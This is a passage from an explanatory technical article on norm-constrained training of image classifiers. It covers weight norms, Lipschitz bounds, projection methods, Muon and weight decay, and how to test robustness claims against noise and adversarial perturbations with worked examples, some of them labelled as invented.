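# Does norm-constrained training make image classifiers robust to noise and adversarial attack, and how should the claim be tested?

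## The claim and the terms needed to test it

Norm-constrained training keeps a chosen measure of the size of a neural network's weights at or below a fixed limit. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes. Weight decay, a related method, shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each training step, which discourages large weights but usually sets no hard limit. Researchers have used both methods on image classifiers, programs that assign a picture to one of several classes, partly in the hope that a network with small weights will react less to small changes in the picture. These changes may be random, like the grain in a photograph taken in poor light, or chosen by an attacker to cause a mistake.

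People support the claim that norm-constrained training makes image classifiers robust with evidence like this invented example. Someone trains two small networks, one with bounded weights and one without, on MNIST, a data set of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits that is easy by current standards. On unaltered test images, the bounded network gets 98.4% right and the plain one 98.0%. After the experimenter adds random noise to the same images, the bounded network gets 86% right and the plain one 80%.

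The numbers are made up, but the design is realistic. *Towards Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2018) compared a new training method with two others, one of which penalised a weight norm. It used only MNIST and trained each method once.

### How a classifier learns and how to test it

An MNIST image is 28 by 28 pixels, so the network receives it as a list of 784 numbers, usually scaled from 0 for no ink to 1 for full ink. The network multiplies this list by a matrix of weights, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, and repeats this through one or more further layers. It finally produces ten raw scores, called logits, one for each digit. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, write the logits for an image x as f_1(x), …, f_C(x), where f is the network and C is the number of classes. The predicted class is the one with the largest logit.

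Training starts from random weights. The experimenter runs the network on labelled images, computes a loss (a number that is large when the correct digit gets a low score), and moves each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After many thousands of these steps, the network classifies most of the 60,000 training images correctly. Its clean accuracy is the share it classifies correctly of the remaining 10,000 images, which are not used in training.

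The margin measures how secure a correct answer is. If y is the true class, the margin is f_y(x) minus the largest of the other logits. For example, if an image shows a 3, the logit for 3 is 7.1, and the next largest logit is 5.9 for 8, then the margin is 1.2. A positive margin means the answer is correct, and a disturbance changes that answer only if it pushes the margin below zero. Margins from two different networks are not directly comparable, because doubling all ten of a network's logits doubles its margin without changing any prediction.

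A network that classifies its training images accurately may still misclassify new ones. In *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, Krogh and Hertz (1991) say that overfitting happens when the network is very complex and the training set holds little information. The network then fits accidental features of its training images as well as the shapes of the digits. The usual symptom is a generalisation gap, meaning that accuracy on training images exceeds accuracy on test images measured under the same condition. A network with 99.9% training accuracy and 98.0% test accuracy has a gap of 1.9 points.

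### The size of weights and the size of disturbances

A norm is a single number that measures the size of a list or matrix of numbers. The two that matter most for weight matrices are the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and the spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. For example, the two-by-two matrix with 3 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has a Frobenius norm of 5, the square root of 9 + 16. Its spectral norm is 4, because it can stretch a vector to at most four times its original length.

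Most theoretical arguments for norm constraints depend on the Lipschitz constant. A function has Lipschitz bound K if the distance between two outputs is never more than K times the distance between the two inputs, and its Lipschitz constant is the smallest such K. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* that, for Euclidean distance, multiplication by a weight matrix has a Lipschitz constant equal to the matrix's spectral norm. The constant can be global, covering all possible inputs, or local, covering only inputs near a given image, and the local value may be far smaller.

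Random noise is simpler to produce than an adversarial attack. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* (2022) describes a typical method, which adds to each pixel an independent random number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. Noisy accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after this change, and it is hard to interpret without σ, which sets the strength of the noise.

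An adversarial perturbation is a change computed to make the network fail. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definition of an adversarial example, which is an altered image x′ that lies within a small distance ε of a natural image x and that the network misclassifies. Without the limit ε, an attacker could draw a different digit.

"Distance" also needs a definition, and two are common. The ℓ2 (Euclidean) distance is the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. If an attacker shifts all 784 pixels by 0.1, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.1 and the ℓ2 distance is 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. If the attacker changes only one pixel, from 0 to 1, both distances are 1. The second change is therefore larger in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2, so a value of ε is uninformative unless the norm is given,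 just as accuracy under noise is uninformative unless σ is given.

Noise and an adversarial attack of the same size can have very different effects. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) shows this with a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to ε raises the pixels with positive weights and lowers those with negative weights, so the effects add up. With n pixels and weights of average magnitude m, the score shifts by ε × m × n. The effects of random changes mostly cancel. For 784 weights of equal magnitude m, an attack with ε = 0.1 shifts the score by 78.4m, whereas Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 typically shifts it by about 2.8m. Both disturbances have an ℓ2 size of about 2.8 before clipping, but the attack shifts the score about √784 = 28 times as far.

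Deep networks are not linear, but they show the same contrast between random noise and adversarial perturbations. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 to MNIST images, enough to make them hard to read, and still measured 51% accuracy. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%.

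### Four claims that the example might support

"Bounded weights make the classifier more robust" can mean at least four things, and a result that refutes one may not refute the others.

The most modest version of the claim is that bounded networks have higher clean accuracy, meaning they classify unaltered images better. In the invented example the difference is 0.4 percentage points, or 40 of 10,000 test images. The claim fails if bounded networks do no better on average than plain ones over repeated training runs from different random starting weights. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports such results for weight decay on MNIST. A decay coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer left training error stuck above 5%, and smaller coefficients gave no benefit.

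A claim about noise concerns how far a network's accuracy drops between clean images and noisy ones at a stated σ. In the example, the plain network drops 18.0 points and the bounded one 12.4. Comparing drops is better than comparing noisy accuracy alone, because a network that is more accurate overall will also score higher on noisy images. The claim would be weakened if bounded networks dropped as much or more at the same σ. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* reports a result close to this. Its training schemes differed little in their robustness to Gaussian noise on FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters). Even a clear difference in drops would not show whether the bound made the network less sensitive or only reduced overfitting.

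Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within ε. The invented experiment contains no attack, so it offers no direct evidence about robust accuracy. Noise testing cannot provide that evidence either, because it samples typical disturbances, while an attacker looks for the worst one. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials, where a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the failure.

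An attack within the stated ε and norm would refute the claim about attacks if it left bounded networks no more accurate than plain ones under equally strong attack. Attacks give only an upper bound on robust accuracy, as *RobustBench* (2020), the paper behind a public ranking of robust classifiers, explains, because a better attack might find errors that the present one missed. Scionis and colleagues warn that a high score may reflect a strong defence or just a weak attack. When they moved ε away from the benchmark's usual value, 17 defences for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes) changed rank by five places or more under ℓ2, so they recommend plotting robust accuracy against ε. A claim that names no ε and no norm is hard to refute. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a stated limit on the attacker, a proposed defence is either unfalsifiable or trivially false.

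The most ambitious claim is that robustness can be guaranteed. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier gets right and for which a proof shows that no perturbation within ε changes its answer. A Lipschitz bound can supply the proof. If the margin has Lipschitz bound K around an image, a perturbation of size ε can lower it by at most K × ε, so an image with a margin above K × ε stays correctly classified. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) proves a result of this kind using only the local Lipschitz constant.

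One wrong answer inside the certified distance would show that the proof or the code has an error. More often, the bound is correct but too large to be useful. Newhouse and colleagues constrained the weights of a 145-million-parameter language model throughout training, but by the time it matched the accuracy of an unconstrained baseline, its Lipschitz bound K had reached 10^264. With a K that large, any realistic margin gives a certified distance of almost zero.

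Small weight norms do not always guarantee stability either. Many networks use batch normalisation, a step that rescales each internal feature according to its values across the current batch of images. In *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove that a network with batch normalisation can have a spectral norm of exactly 1 in every layer and still have a Lipschitz constant that grows exponentially with depth. They chose the weights in their proof to produce this growth, so the theorem does not show that every batch-normalised network is fragile. But any general argument that a network is provably stable because each layer has a small norm must also account for the normalisation.

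For a given ε and norm, certified accuracy is at most the true robust accuracy, which is at most the accuracy measured under any particular attack. A certificate for 60% of the test images therefore proves that robust accuracy is at least 60%, while 60% accuracy under an attack shows only that robust accuracy is no higher than 60%.

### Where the idea came from

Researchers used small weights to reduce overfitting long before they studied adversarial images. Krogh and Hertz, who credit the idea to Geoffrey Hinton's work in 1987, added half of λ times the sum of squared weights to the training loss, where λ sets the penalty's strength. They proved that, for linear networks, this penalty picks the smallest weights that solve the problem and, with a well-chosen λ, suppresses some of the effect of noise in the training targets, the answers the network had to learn. The theorem therefore does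 not support a claim about noisy pixels. *For valid generalization, the size of the weights is more important than …* (Bartlett, 1996) then showed that for networks with small weights and small training error, generalisation depends on the size of the weights rather than their number.

The argument for small weights extends easily from overfitting to input noise. In the textbook *Neural Smithing*, Reed and Marks (1999) observe that large weights tend to make outputs change a lot when inputs change slightly. For linear models, course notes from the University of Edinburgh state that training with Gaussian noise on the inputs has, on average, the same effect as penalizing squared weights.

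Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines*, studied a type of linear classifier trained to minimise its error under the worst disturbance an adversary could make to the training points, with a limit of c on the total disturbance across all points. They proved that when no linear boundary separates the classes perfectly, this is the same problem as ordinary training plus a penalty of c times the norm of the weights, because a disturbance of length c can shift a linear score by at most that much. They also argued that robustness is why these classifiers generalise well. If so, "more robust" and "less overfitted" are not rival explanations for linear classifiers. The proof does not extend to deep networks, where one can occur without the other.

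Szegedy and colleagues brought the idea to deep networks in the paper that made adversarial examples famous. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of a whole network by multiplying the bounds of its layers. *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks* (2018) credits this as the first such upper bound. They noted that a small product would rule out adversarial examples within some distance, but a large one does not prove that any exist. They suggested penalising the layer bounds during training in the hope of improving generalisation. Their MNIST figures already showed two of the four claims conflicting. In a classifier with no hidden layers, much stronger weight decay raised the average distortion needed to fool it from 0.062 to 0.14, but also raised test error from 7.4% to 20%.

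Later work made resistance to attack the main purpose. *Parseval Networks* (2017) keeps the Lipschitz constant of every hidden layer small, for instance at 1, to reduce sensitivity to small perturbations. Newhouse and colleagues make a recent version of the claim. They compared two CIFAR-10 networks with the same 45% clean accuracy, and the one with a Lipschitz bound of 15.2 kept more of its accuracy under ℓ2 attack than the one with a bound of 7,618.8. This is a better comparison than the invented one because the networks have equal clean accuracy. But they also had different optimisers, the procedures that turn gradients into weight updates, so we can't tell how much of the difference came from the bound.

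## How to bound weight norms during training

Bounding a network's weights requires choosing which norm to limit, in which layers and at what value, and whether to discourage large weights with a penalty or rule them out with a hard limit. Two networks with bounded weights can therefore respond very differently to a changed pixel.

### Choosing the norm, the layers and the limit

The weight norm should match the norm used to measure the disturbance. For ℓ2 disturbances, the natural choice is the spectral norm, since it is the layer's Lipschitz constant for Euclidean distance. For ℓ∞ disturbances, it is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of the matrix. If each input changes by at most 0.1, each output changes by at most 0.1 times that sum.

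The Frobenius norm takes less computation than the spectral norm and is never smaller, so limiting it also limits the spectral norm. However, it can rule out matrices that don't stretch their inputs. For example, the 256 × 256 identity matrix leaves every input unchanged and has a spectral norm of 1, but its Frobenius norm is 16.

Layers of different shapes may need different limits. Newhouse and colleagues multiply the spectral norm by √(inputs/outputs), as do Pethick, Xie and colleagues (2025) in *Training Deep Learning Models with Norm-Constrained LMOs*. This rescaled norm compares the typical size of one output with that of one input. Limiting it to 1 allows a spectral norm of 1 in a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, but only √(10/256) = 0.20 in a final layer with 256 inputs and 10 outputs. For the first layer of an image network, Pethick and colleagues never set the spectral limit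 below 1, even when there are more pixels than units. For the last layer, they also offer the option of capping the length of each row or the largest single weight.

Experimenters often leave the biases (constants that a layer adds to its outputs) unconstrained, as *Better Training using Weight-Constrained Stochastic Dynamics* (Leimkuhler, Vlaar and colleagues, 2021) typically does. This does not affect a Lipschitz bound, because a bias adds the same amount to the layer's output for the original image and the altered one.

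There is no formula for choosing the limit. In a plain three-layer network without normalisation, lowering each layer's spectral limit from 2 to 1 reduces the Lipschitz bound from 8 to 1, but may also reduce accuracy. Newhouse and colleagues found no principled way to choose and tried many values. Their language model reached 21.2% accuracy with a limit of 1 per matrix, and they had to raise the limit to 16 to match the baseline's 39.4%. A practical approach is to train an unconstrained network first, record its norms, and try several limits below them.

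### Penalties and hard limits

Krogh and Hertz's penalty on squared weights has gradient λW, where λ is the penalty's strength, so a step of plain gradient descent with learning rate η and loss gradient G becomes

W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηG.

This is weight decay, and it takes one extra multiplication per weight. With Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight separately, the penalty and the decay are no longer equivalent. Adam with a penalty mixes λW into its running averages of the gradient, whereas AdamW keeps λW out of those averages and shrinks the weights directly (Xie and Li, 2024, *Implicit Bias of AdamW*).

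A penalty can also target the spectral norm. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* describes Yoshida and Miyato's version, which adds λ times the sum of the layers' squared spectral norms to the loss. The penalty's gradient acts only on the direction that each layer's weight matrix stretches most.

With either penalty, the final norm depends on a balance between the shrinkage and the gradients, so the experimenter does not know it in advance. A stronger penalty acts more like a hard limit, but Leimkuhler and colleagues point out that very strong penalties require a lower learning rate. For example, a penalty of (c/2)w² on a single weight multiplies that weight by 1 − ηc at each step, where η is the learning rate. If η = 0.1 and c is above 20, the multiplier is below −1, so the weight flips sign and grows at each step until training breaks down.

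Projection avoids this problem. After an ordinary training step, the program moves the weights back into the permitted region if they have left it. Another option is to reparameterise the weights, as in weight normalisation (2016), which *MuonGS* (2026) gives as an early example of norm control. This method stores each row of a matrix as a direction and a separate length, so the experimenter can fix or cap the length.

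### One matrix, five projections

In the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), each row holds the weights that feed one unit. The matrix stretches the vector (1, 1) to (3, 3) and leaves (1, −1) unchanged, so its singular values, the stretch factors along its principal directions, are 3 and 1. Its spectral norm is the larger of these, 3. Its Frobenius norm is √10 ≈ 3.16, and each row has length √5 ≈ 2.24. Suppose the limit is 2.

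Max-norm projection caps the length ‖W_i‖ of each row at a limit r. After every gradient step, it multiplies row i by min(1, r/‖W_i‖), according to the course page *MNIST with multilayer perceptrons*. Here the multiplier is 2/2.24 = 0.89 for both rows. The spectral norm falls only to 2.68, because the rows point in similar directions and their effects add up.

*Muown* (Lion, Hübler and colleagues, 2026) makes this relation exact by showing that the squared spectral norm equals the squared length of the longest row times a factor that measures how closely the rows align. For the original matrix, this gives 5 × 1.8 = 9. In the worst case, where all 256 rows are identical, the spectral norm is 16 times the row length. In the paper's tests on a language model with 500 million parameters, however, the alignment factor stayed stable after a brief early rise, and freezing the row lengths removed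 the steady growth in spectral norm. A row limit may therefore control the spectral norm reasonably well in practice, though this evidence comes from language models and gives no guarantee for image classifiers.

Projection onto a Frobenius ball (the set of all matrices with Frobenius norm at most r) treats the whole matrix as one long list of numbers:

W ← W × min(1, r/‖W‖_F).

The multiplier is 2/3.16 = 0.63, which gives rows (1.26, 0.63) and (0.63, 1.26). This is the nearest matrix within the limit, measured by the sum of squared changes to the weights.

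Spectral normalisation instead divides W by its spectral norm σ₁, the largest singular value. In its original form, this makes the norm exactly 1, even if it was smaller before. To impose only an upper limit σ_max, the experimenter multiplies W by min(1, σ_max/σ₁).

The usual way to estimate σ₁ is power iteration. The program starts with a random vector v of length 1, computes u = Wv, then computes Wᵀu (Wᵀ is W with rows and columns exchanged), rescales the result to length 1 and uses it as the next v. The length of Wv approaches σ₁ from below. For the example matrix, starting from v = (1, 0), the estimates are 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998. A program that stops early therefore divides by too small a number and leaves the norm slightly above the limit.

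Spectral normalisation shrinks every singular value, including those already within the limit, whereas singular value clipping changes only those above it. Clipping decomposes the matrix as W = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and replaces each value σ with min(σ, σ_max), where σ_max is the limit. The decomposition is slow for large matrices, especially when repeated after every training step.

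Orthogonalisation pushes all singular values towards the same number. The polynomial in *Parseval Networks* replaces W with (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW, where β is a small positive number. This turns each singular value x into (1 + β)x − βx³. A value of 1 does not change, values slightly above 1 fall, and positive values below 1 rise. With β = 0.1, 0.8 becomes 0.829. Newhouse and colleagues cite Miyato and colleagues' objection that forcing every singular value towards 1 limits the information the matrix can carry. The example matrix shows this, since complete orthogonalisation turns it into a multiple of the identity.

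| Method, with limit 2 | Rows afterwards | Singular values | Work per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3, 1 | None |
| Max-norm projection | (1.79, 0.89), (0.89, 1.79) | 2.68, 0.89 | One pass over the weights |
| Frobenius projection | (1.26, 0.63), (0.63, 1.26) | 1.90, 0.63 | One pass over the weights |
| Spectral normalisation | (1.33, 0.67), (0.67, 1.33) | 2, 0.67 | Two matrix–vector products per iteration |
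| Singular value clipping | (1.5, 0.5), (0.5, 1.5) | 2, 1 | A full singular value decomposition |
| Complete orthogonalisation, scaled to 2 | (2, 0), (0, 2) | 2, 2 | Several matrix–matrix products |

### The spectral soft cap

Newhouse and colleagues designed the spectral soft cap to approximate clipping without the decomposition. It applies the polynomial x − αx³ to each singular value x, then applies x + αx³ to the result, where α ≥ 0 sets the strength. As in the Parseval update, the program computes the cubic term as WWᵀW, which cubes each singular value separately. The two cubic terms almost cancel when x is small and leave a net reduction when x is large.

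The program chooses α to offset the most that one training step can add. If the optimiser's step has a spectral norm of at most η, a singular value at the limit can grow to k = σ_max(1 − λη) + η. The right α brings k back to σ_max, which means solving

k − 3k⁵α² + 3k⁷α³ − k⁹α⁴ = σ_max

for the smallest α that works. With a limit of 2, a learning rate of 0.1 and no weight decay, k is 2.1 and α is about 0.031. The cap then reduces 2.1 to 2.0 but lowers a singular value of 1 only to 0.997. Newhouse and colleagues also tried a "hard cap" that follows min(σ, σ_max) more closely. Its approximation error stays the same as the learning rate falls, so errors can build up late in training.

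They compared seven constraint methods on a three-layer network for CIFAR-10. Spectral normalisation, the soft cap and the hard cap came within one percentage point of the accuracy of ordinary weight decay, and the other methods came within four. All runs used the Muon optimiser, which provides the known step size that the soft cap needs.

### Why weight decay becomes a hard limit under Muon

Muon, introduced in 2024 and now common in language-model training, averages recent gradients into a matrix and replaces all of its non-zero singular values with 1. The resulting matrix U has a spectral norm of 1 however large or small the gradients were. With weight decay, the training step is

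W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU.

Let w be the spectral norm of W before the step. The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, so the new norm is at most (1 − λη)w + η. Growth and shrinkage balance when

w = w(1 − λη) + η,

which simplifies to ληw = η, and so w = 1/λ. If w is above 1/λ, the decay removes more than the update can add and the norm must fall. If w is below 1/λ, no single step can carry it past that value (provided ηλ is at most 1). A decay coefficient of 0.1 therefore limits the spectral norm to 10.

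The learning rate does not affect the limit, but it determines how quickly norms above the limit shrink toward it. Chen, Li and Liu (2025), in *Muon Optimizes Under Spectral Norm Constraints*, prove that each step multiplies any excess over the limit by at most 1 − ηλ. With η = 0.02 and λ = 0.1, that factor is 0.998, so the excess halves within about 350 steps.

Their proof gives a limit of b/λ for any norm and any optimiser whose update, before multiplication by η, has norm at most b. Weight decay usually sets no hard limit because b isn't known in advance. Under plain gradient descent, for example, b is the norm of the largest gradient that will occur during training. An experimenter could set b by clipping each gradient matrix to a Frobenius norm of c, which would give a limit of c/λ by the same argument.

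The limit is accurate only if the value of b is. Muon implementations compute U approximately, and *When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the limit becomes (1 + ε)/λ if the spectral norm of U can exceed 1 by up to ε. Deliberate rescaling has a larger effect. Following earlier work, Lion and colleagues multiply Muon's steps by 0.2√max(m, n) for an m × n matrix so that the steps match the typical size of Adam's. This factor is 5.6 for a first layer with 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so a decay coefficient of 0.1 would give a limit of 56 instead of 10.

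AdamW sets no comparable limit on the spectral norm. It divides each weight's averaged gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each entry of the update usually lies roughly between −1 and 1. Xie and Li prove that if AdamW converges when it uses the whole training set at every step, each weight ends up between −1/λ and 1/λ, under mild conditions on its settings. But many moderate entries can combine into a large spectral norm. With λ = 0.1, each weight can be as large as 10, so a 256 × 784 matrix could have a spectral norm of 10 × √(256 × 784) = 4,480.

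Because of this difference, an experimenter who switches from AdamW to Muon and keeps the same decay coefficient changes the constraint as well as the optimiser. Newhouse and colleagues trained 1,600 fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and found that weight decay and spectral normalisation gave a better trade-off between loss and Lipschitz bound with Muon than with AdamW. They suggest that Muon's bounded steps may be the reason.

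### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called the kernel, across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. When the layer has several input and output channels (separate arrays of pixel or feature values), the kernel is a four-dimensional array. A common shortcut flattens the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and takes that matrix's spectral norm. Liang and Huang (2020), in *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, point out that this is not the layer's true norm.

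The norm of the flattened kernel can be smaller than the layer's norm because it describes the effect on only one patch of the image. The layer acts on all patches at once, and because they overlap, a single pixel contributes to several outputs. For example, a 3 × 3 kernel with 1/9 in every position replaces each pixel by the average of its neighbourhood. Flattened, it is a row of nine numbers with length √(9 × 1/81) = 0.33. But averaging leaves a uniformly grey image almost unchanged, so the layer's norm must be close to 1. For a 28 × 28 image with a border of zeros, it is 0.99. An experimenter who limited the flattened norm to 0.33 would therefore have allowed three times as much stretching as intended.

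For ℓ∞ disturbances, Liang and Huang give an exact formula that needs only the kernel:

‖conv‖_∞ = max over i of Σ_j Σ_k Σ_t |K_{i,j,k,t}|.

Here i is the output channel, j is the input channel, and k and t are the row and column within the kernel. The formula adds up the absolute values of all the weights that feed each output channel and takes the largest total. For the averaging kernel, this is 9 × 1/9 = 1. The formula holds for any stride (the number of pixels the kernel moves at a time) and with zero padding, as long as the kernel fits entirely inside the unpadded image in at least one position. To enforce a limit, the program can scale down the weights of any output channel whose total exceeds it.

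No equally simple exact formula exists for ℓ2 disturbances. Liang and Huang prove an upper bound equal to the square root of the number of output positions times the square root of the sum of squared kernel weights. For the averaging kernel this gives 28 × 0.33 = 9.3, more than nine times the true value. They also argue that a limit on the ℓ∞ norm can replace a spectral limit, because each norm bounds the other up to a factor that depends on the matrix's dimensions. That factor is 28 for a single 28 × 28 output, so the converted bound is valid but very loose.

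Power iteration is more accurate. It doesn't require writing out the full matrix, because the program can compute Wv by running the convolution without its bias and Wᵀu by running the corresponding transposed convolution. *Exact Spectral Norm Regularization for Neural Networks* uses these forward and backward passes to estimate the spectral norm of a whole network's local linear map, and the same procedure works for one layer. A method by Sedghi, Gupta and Long can clip the singular values of a convolution, but it takes a lot of computation and requires a stride of 1.

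### Checking that the limit took effect

The experimenter should log the norm of every layer throughout training, measured after each projection, rather than rely on the formula for the limit, 1/λ. In *Musec*, Liu, Wang and Luo (2026) tried decay coefficients (λ) from 0.096 to 1.2 with Muon, which would imply spectral limits between about 10 and 0.8 if every step had the standard size. But the logged norms in one of their language models reached 300 to 400. They attribute the growth to Muon taking equally large steps in strong and weak gradient directions, but steps of the standard size cannot push norms that far past 1/λ, so the code probably scaled the steps or the decay differently than the formula assumes.

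Logging can also expose a faulty constraint method. Newhouse and colleagues tested a "spectral hammer", which resets only the largest singular value to the limit after each step. Muon can raise several at once, and the hidden layer's norm rose above its target. If the program estimates norms by power iteration, a full singular value decomposition is worth computing at the end of training, because power iteration underestimates them. For convolutions, the log should show the norm of the operation, not of the flattened kernel.

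The log must include the last layer, because if that layer is unconstrained, training can use it to make up for whatever the limit removed from earlier layers. In the many networks that use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero, halving one layer's weights and biases and doubling the next layer's weights leaves every output unchanged. Fixed or learned multipliers can compensate in the same way, so the log must include them too. For example, the language model for which Newhouse and colleagues report a Lipschitz bound of 10 multiplies its final logits by 8. Batch normalisation can also cancel a limit by rescaling the outputs of the preceding layer.

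Finally, a norm limit has no effect if the weights never reach it. Yan and colleagues use a decay coefficient of 0.0005, which gives a theoretical spectral limit of about 2,000 per layer. They train their vision transformers (image classifiers built like language models) on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, or passes through the images, in batches of 128, which takes about 39,100 steps. Even if the learning rate stayed at its initial 0.001 instead of falling, steps of the standard size could raise a layer's norm by at most about 39 over the whole run. The limit of 2,000 therefore could not have affected those networks, although the decay still shrank their weights slightly.

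When training uses projection to bound the norms, the program can count how often the projection changed each matrix to check whether the bound had any effect. If the count is zero for every layer, the network was in effect unconstrained, and any difference in its accuracy on noisy or attacked images has some other cause.

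## What a norm bound can and cannot change

Simple geometry shows how a limit on the weights affects a linear classifier. With two classes, the classifier computes one score, w·x + b, where w·x is the sum of each input times its weight and b is the bias. A positive score means one class and a negative score the other, so the boundary is the set of points with a score of zero. The Euclidean distance from an image to the boundary is the absolute value of its score divided by ‖w‖, the length of the weight vector.

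For example, a classifier with two inputs, weights w = (3, 4) and a bias of −4 gives the point (2, 2) a score of 6 + 8 − 4 = 10. Since ‖w‖ is 5, the point is 10/5 = 2 away from the boundary. An attacker who moves it by 2 straight towards the boundary reaches (0.8, 0.4), where the score is 0. Halving both weights and the bias reduces the score to 5 and the norm to 2.5, so the distance is still 2, and the classifier still gives the same answer for every point.

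The same holds for ℓ∞ attacks, where the distance is the score divided by the sum of the absolute weights. In the example this is 10/7 = 1.43, before and after halving.

A smaller norm therefore does not by itself make a linear classifier more robust. A norm limit can help only if it changes the decision boundary that training finds.

### How a limit changes the boundary

Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, explain how this can happen through the loss. Let s be the score, signed so that a correct answer is positive. The usual loss for one image is log(1 + e^(−s)). Since s equals ‖w‖ times the image's distance from the boundary, the norm determines how quickly the loss falls as the distance grows.

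If ‖w‖ is 5, two correctly classified images at distances 2 and 0.2 from the boundary have scores of 10 and 1. The loss is about 5,900 times steeper for the nearer image, so training adjusts the boundary almost entirely to suit that image. If ‖w‖ is 0.5, the scores are 1 and 0.1, and the loss is only 1.8 times steeper for the nearer image, so both images influence the boundary.

A classifier that already gets every training image right can keep lowering its loss just by lengthening w. If the length of w is limited, the classifier eventually has to move the boundary instead. An invented training set shows how this can change the result. Two boundaries both classify every image correctly. Boundary A is 0.9 away from every image, while boundary B is 2 away from 90% of the images and 0.2 away from the other 10%.

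| | Average loss, ‖w‖ = 0.5 | Average loss, ‖w‖ = 5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary A | 0.493 | 0.011 | 100% | 0% |
| Boundary B | 0.346 | 0.031 | 90% | 90% |

Training favors B, which has the larger average distance, when the limit is 0.5, and A, which has the larger minimum distance, when the limit is 5. Which of them is more robust depends on ε, so a tighter limit is not always better, even for linear classifiers.

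On real digits the effect can be large. Galloway and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST and attacked it by changing each pixel by up to 0.25 (an ℓ∞ attack). The strongest such attack on a linear classifier is known exactly, so the results cannot be due to a weak attack. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* had reported 1.6% error on clean images and 99% under this attack. With a strong penalty on squared weights, Galloway and colleagues measured about 4% error on clean images and 64% under attack. With a penalty on absolute weights, which matches the ℓ∞ attack, the errors were about 4% and 43%.

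The gain came with a 2.4-point drop in clean accuracy. The comparison also uses a baseline from another paper, so differences in training may account for part of the gain. At a high setting, the matching penalty put most of the weight on a few pixels, and an attacker who changed only those pixels could quickly reduce the classifier's accuracy to chance.

For a linear classifier, adversarial training shifts all the distances by a fixed amount, whereas a norm limit rescales them. Galloway and colleagues show that an ℓ2 attack of size ε replaces each distance d with d − ε, so the loss becomes log(1 + e^(−‖w‖(d − ε))).

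### Noise and attack at the same distance

If an image is 2 away from a linear boundary, an attacker can reach the boundary with a step of length 2, but much larger random noise rarely changes the classifier's answer. Suppose the image has 784 pixels and the experimenter adds Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 to each, without clipping. The noise has a length of about 0.5 × √784 = 14, seven times the distance to the boundary. But only the part of the noise that points towards the boundary matters. That part is Gaussian with standard deviation 0.5, so it must exceed four standard deviations to change the answer, which happens with a probability of about 0.00003.

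The probability of an error depends only on the distance divided by σ. If the distance were 1 instead of 2, the probability would be 2.3%, and at 0.5 it would be 16%. Errors under noise therefore come mostly from images close to the boundary.

Noisy accuracy therefore does not determine robust accuracy, even for linear classifiers. In the invented example, boundary A has 96.4% accuracy and boundary B has 96.6% under noise with σ = 0.5, so a noise test at that strength would hardly distinguish them. An attack with ε = 1, however, leaves one with 0% accuracy and the other with 90%.

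*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves a general version of this contrast. If r is the distance from an image to the nearest boundary and d is the number of pixels, a disturbance in a random direction typically has to be about √d × r long to change the answer. For MNIST, √d is 28. An attacker who can choose the best disturbance within a random subspace, meaning all combinations of m randomly chosen directions, needs a length of only about √(d/m) × r. If m is 1% of d, that is about ten times r.

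For linear classifiers, the theorem needs no further assumption about the boundary. For other classifiers, the boundary must be nearly flat, because a curved boundary can be much closer along a random direction. Fawzi and colleagues measure flatness by the largest ball that fits against the boundary on either side without crossing it. For a single random direction in 784 dimensions, their condition requires the ball's radius to be at least 3,920 times r.

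They plotted two-dimensional slices of trained networks' boundaries, which looked almost flat except where several classes met, but they didn't measure the curvature directly. They also tested the √(d/m) rule on four networks trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs). For subspaces with at least 1% of the image's dimensions, the average length needed was within 10% of the prediction. For a single random direction, the theorem allows a much wider range.

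Where the rule holds, doubling an image's distance from the boundary doubles the size of the noise or attack needed to cross it. A norm limit that increases this distance should therefore help against both. But the limit could also raise accuracy under noise by moving a few very close images further from the boundary, without protecting most images against an attack of useful size.

### The Lipschitz bound and the certified radius

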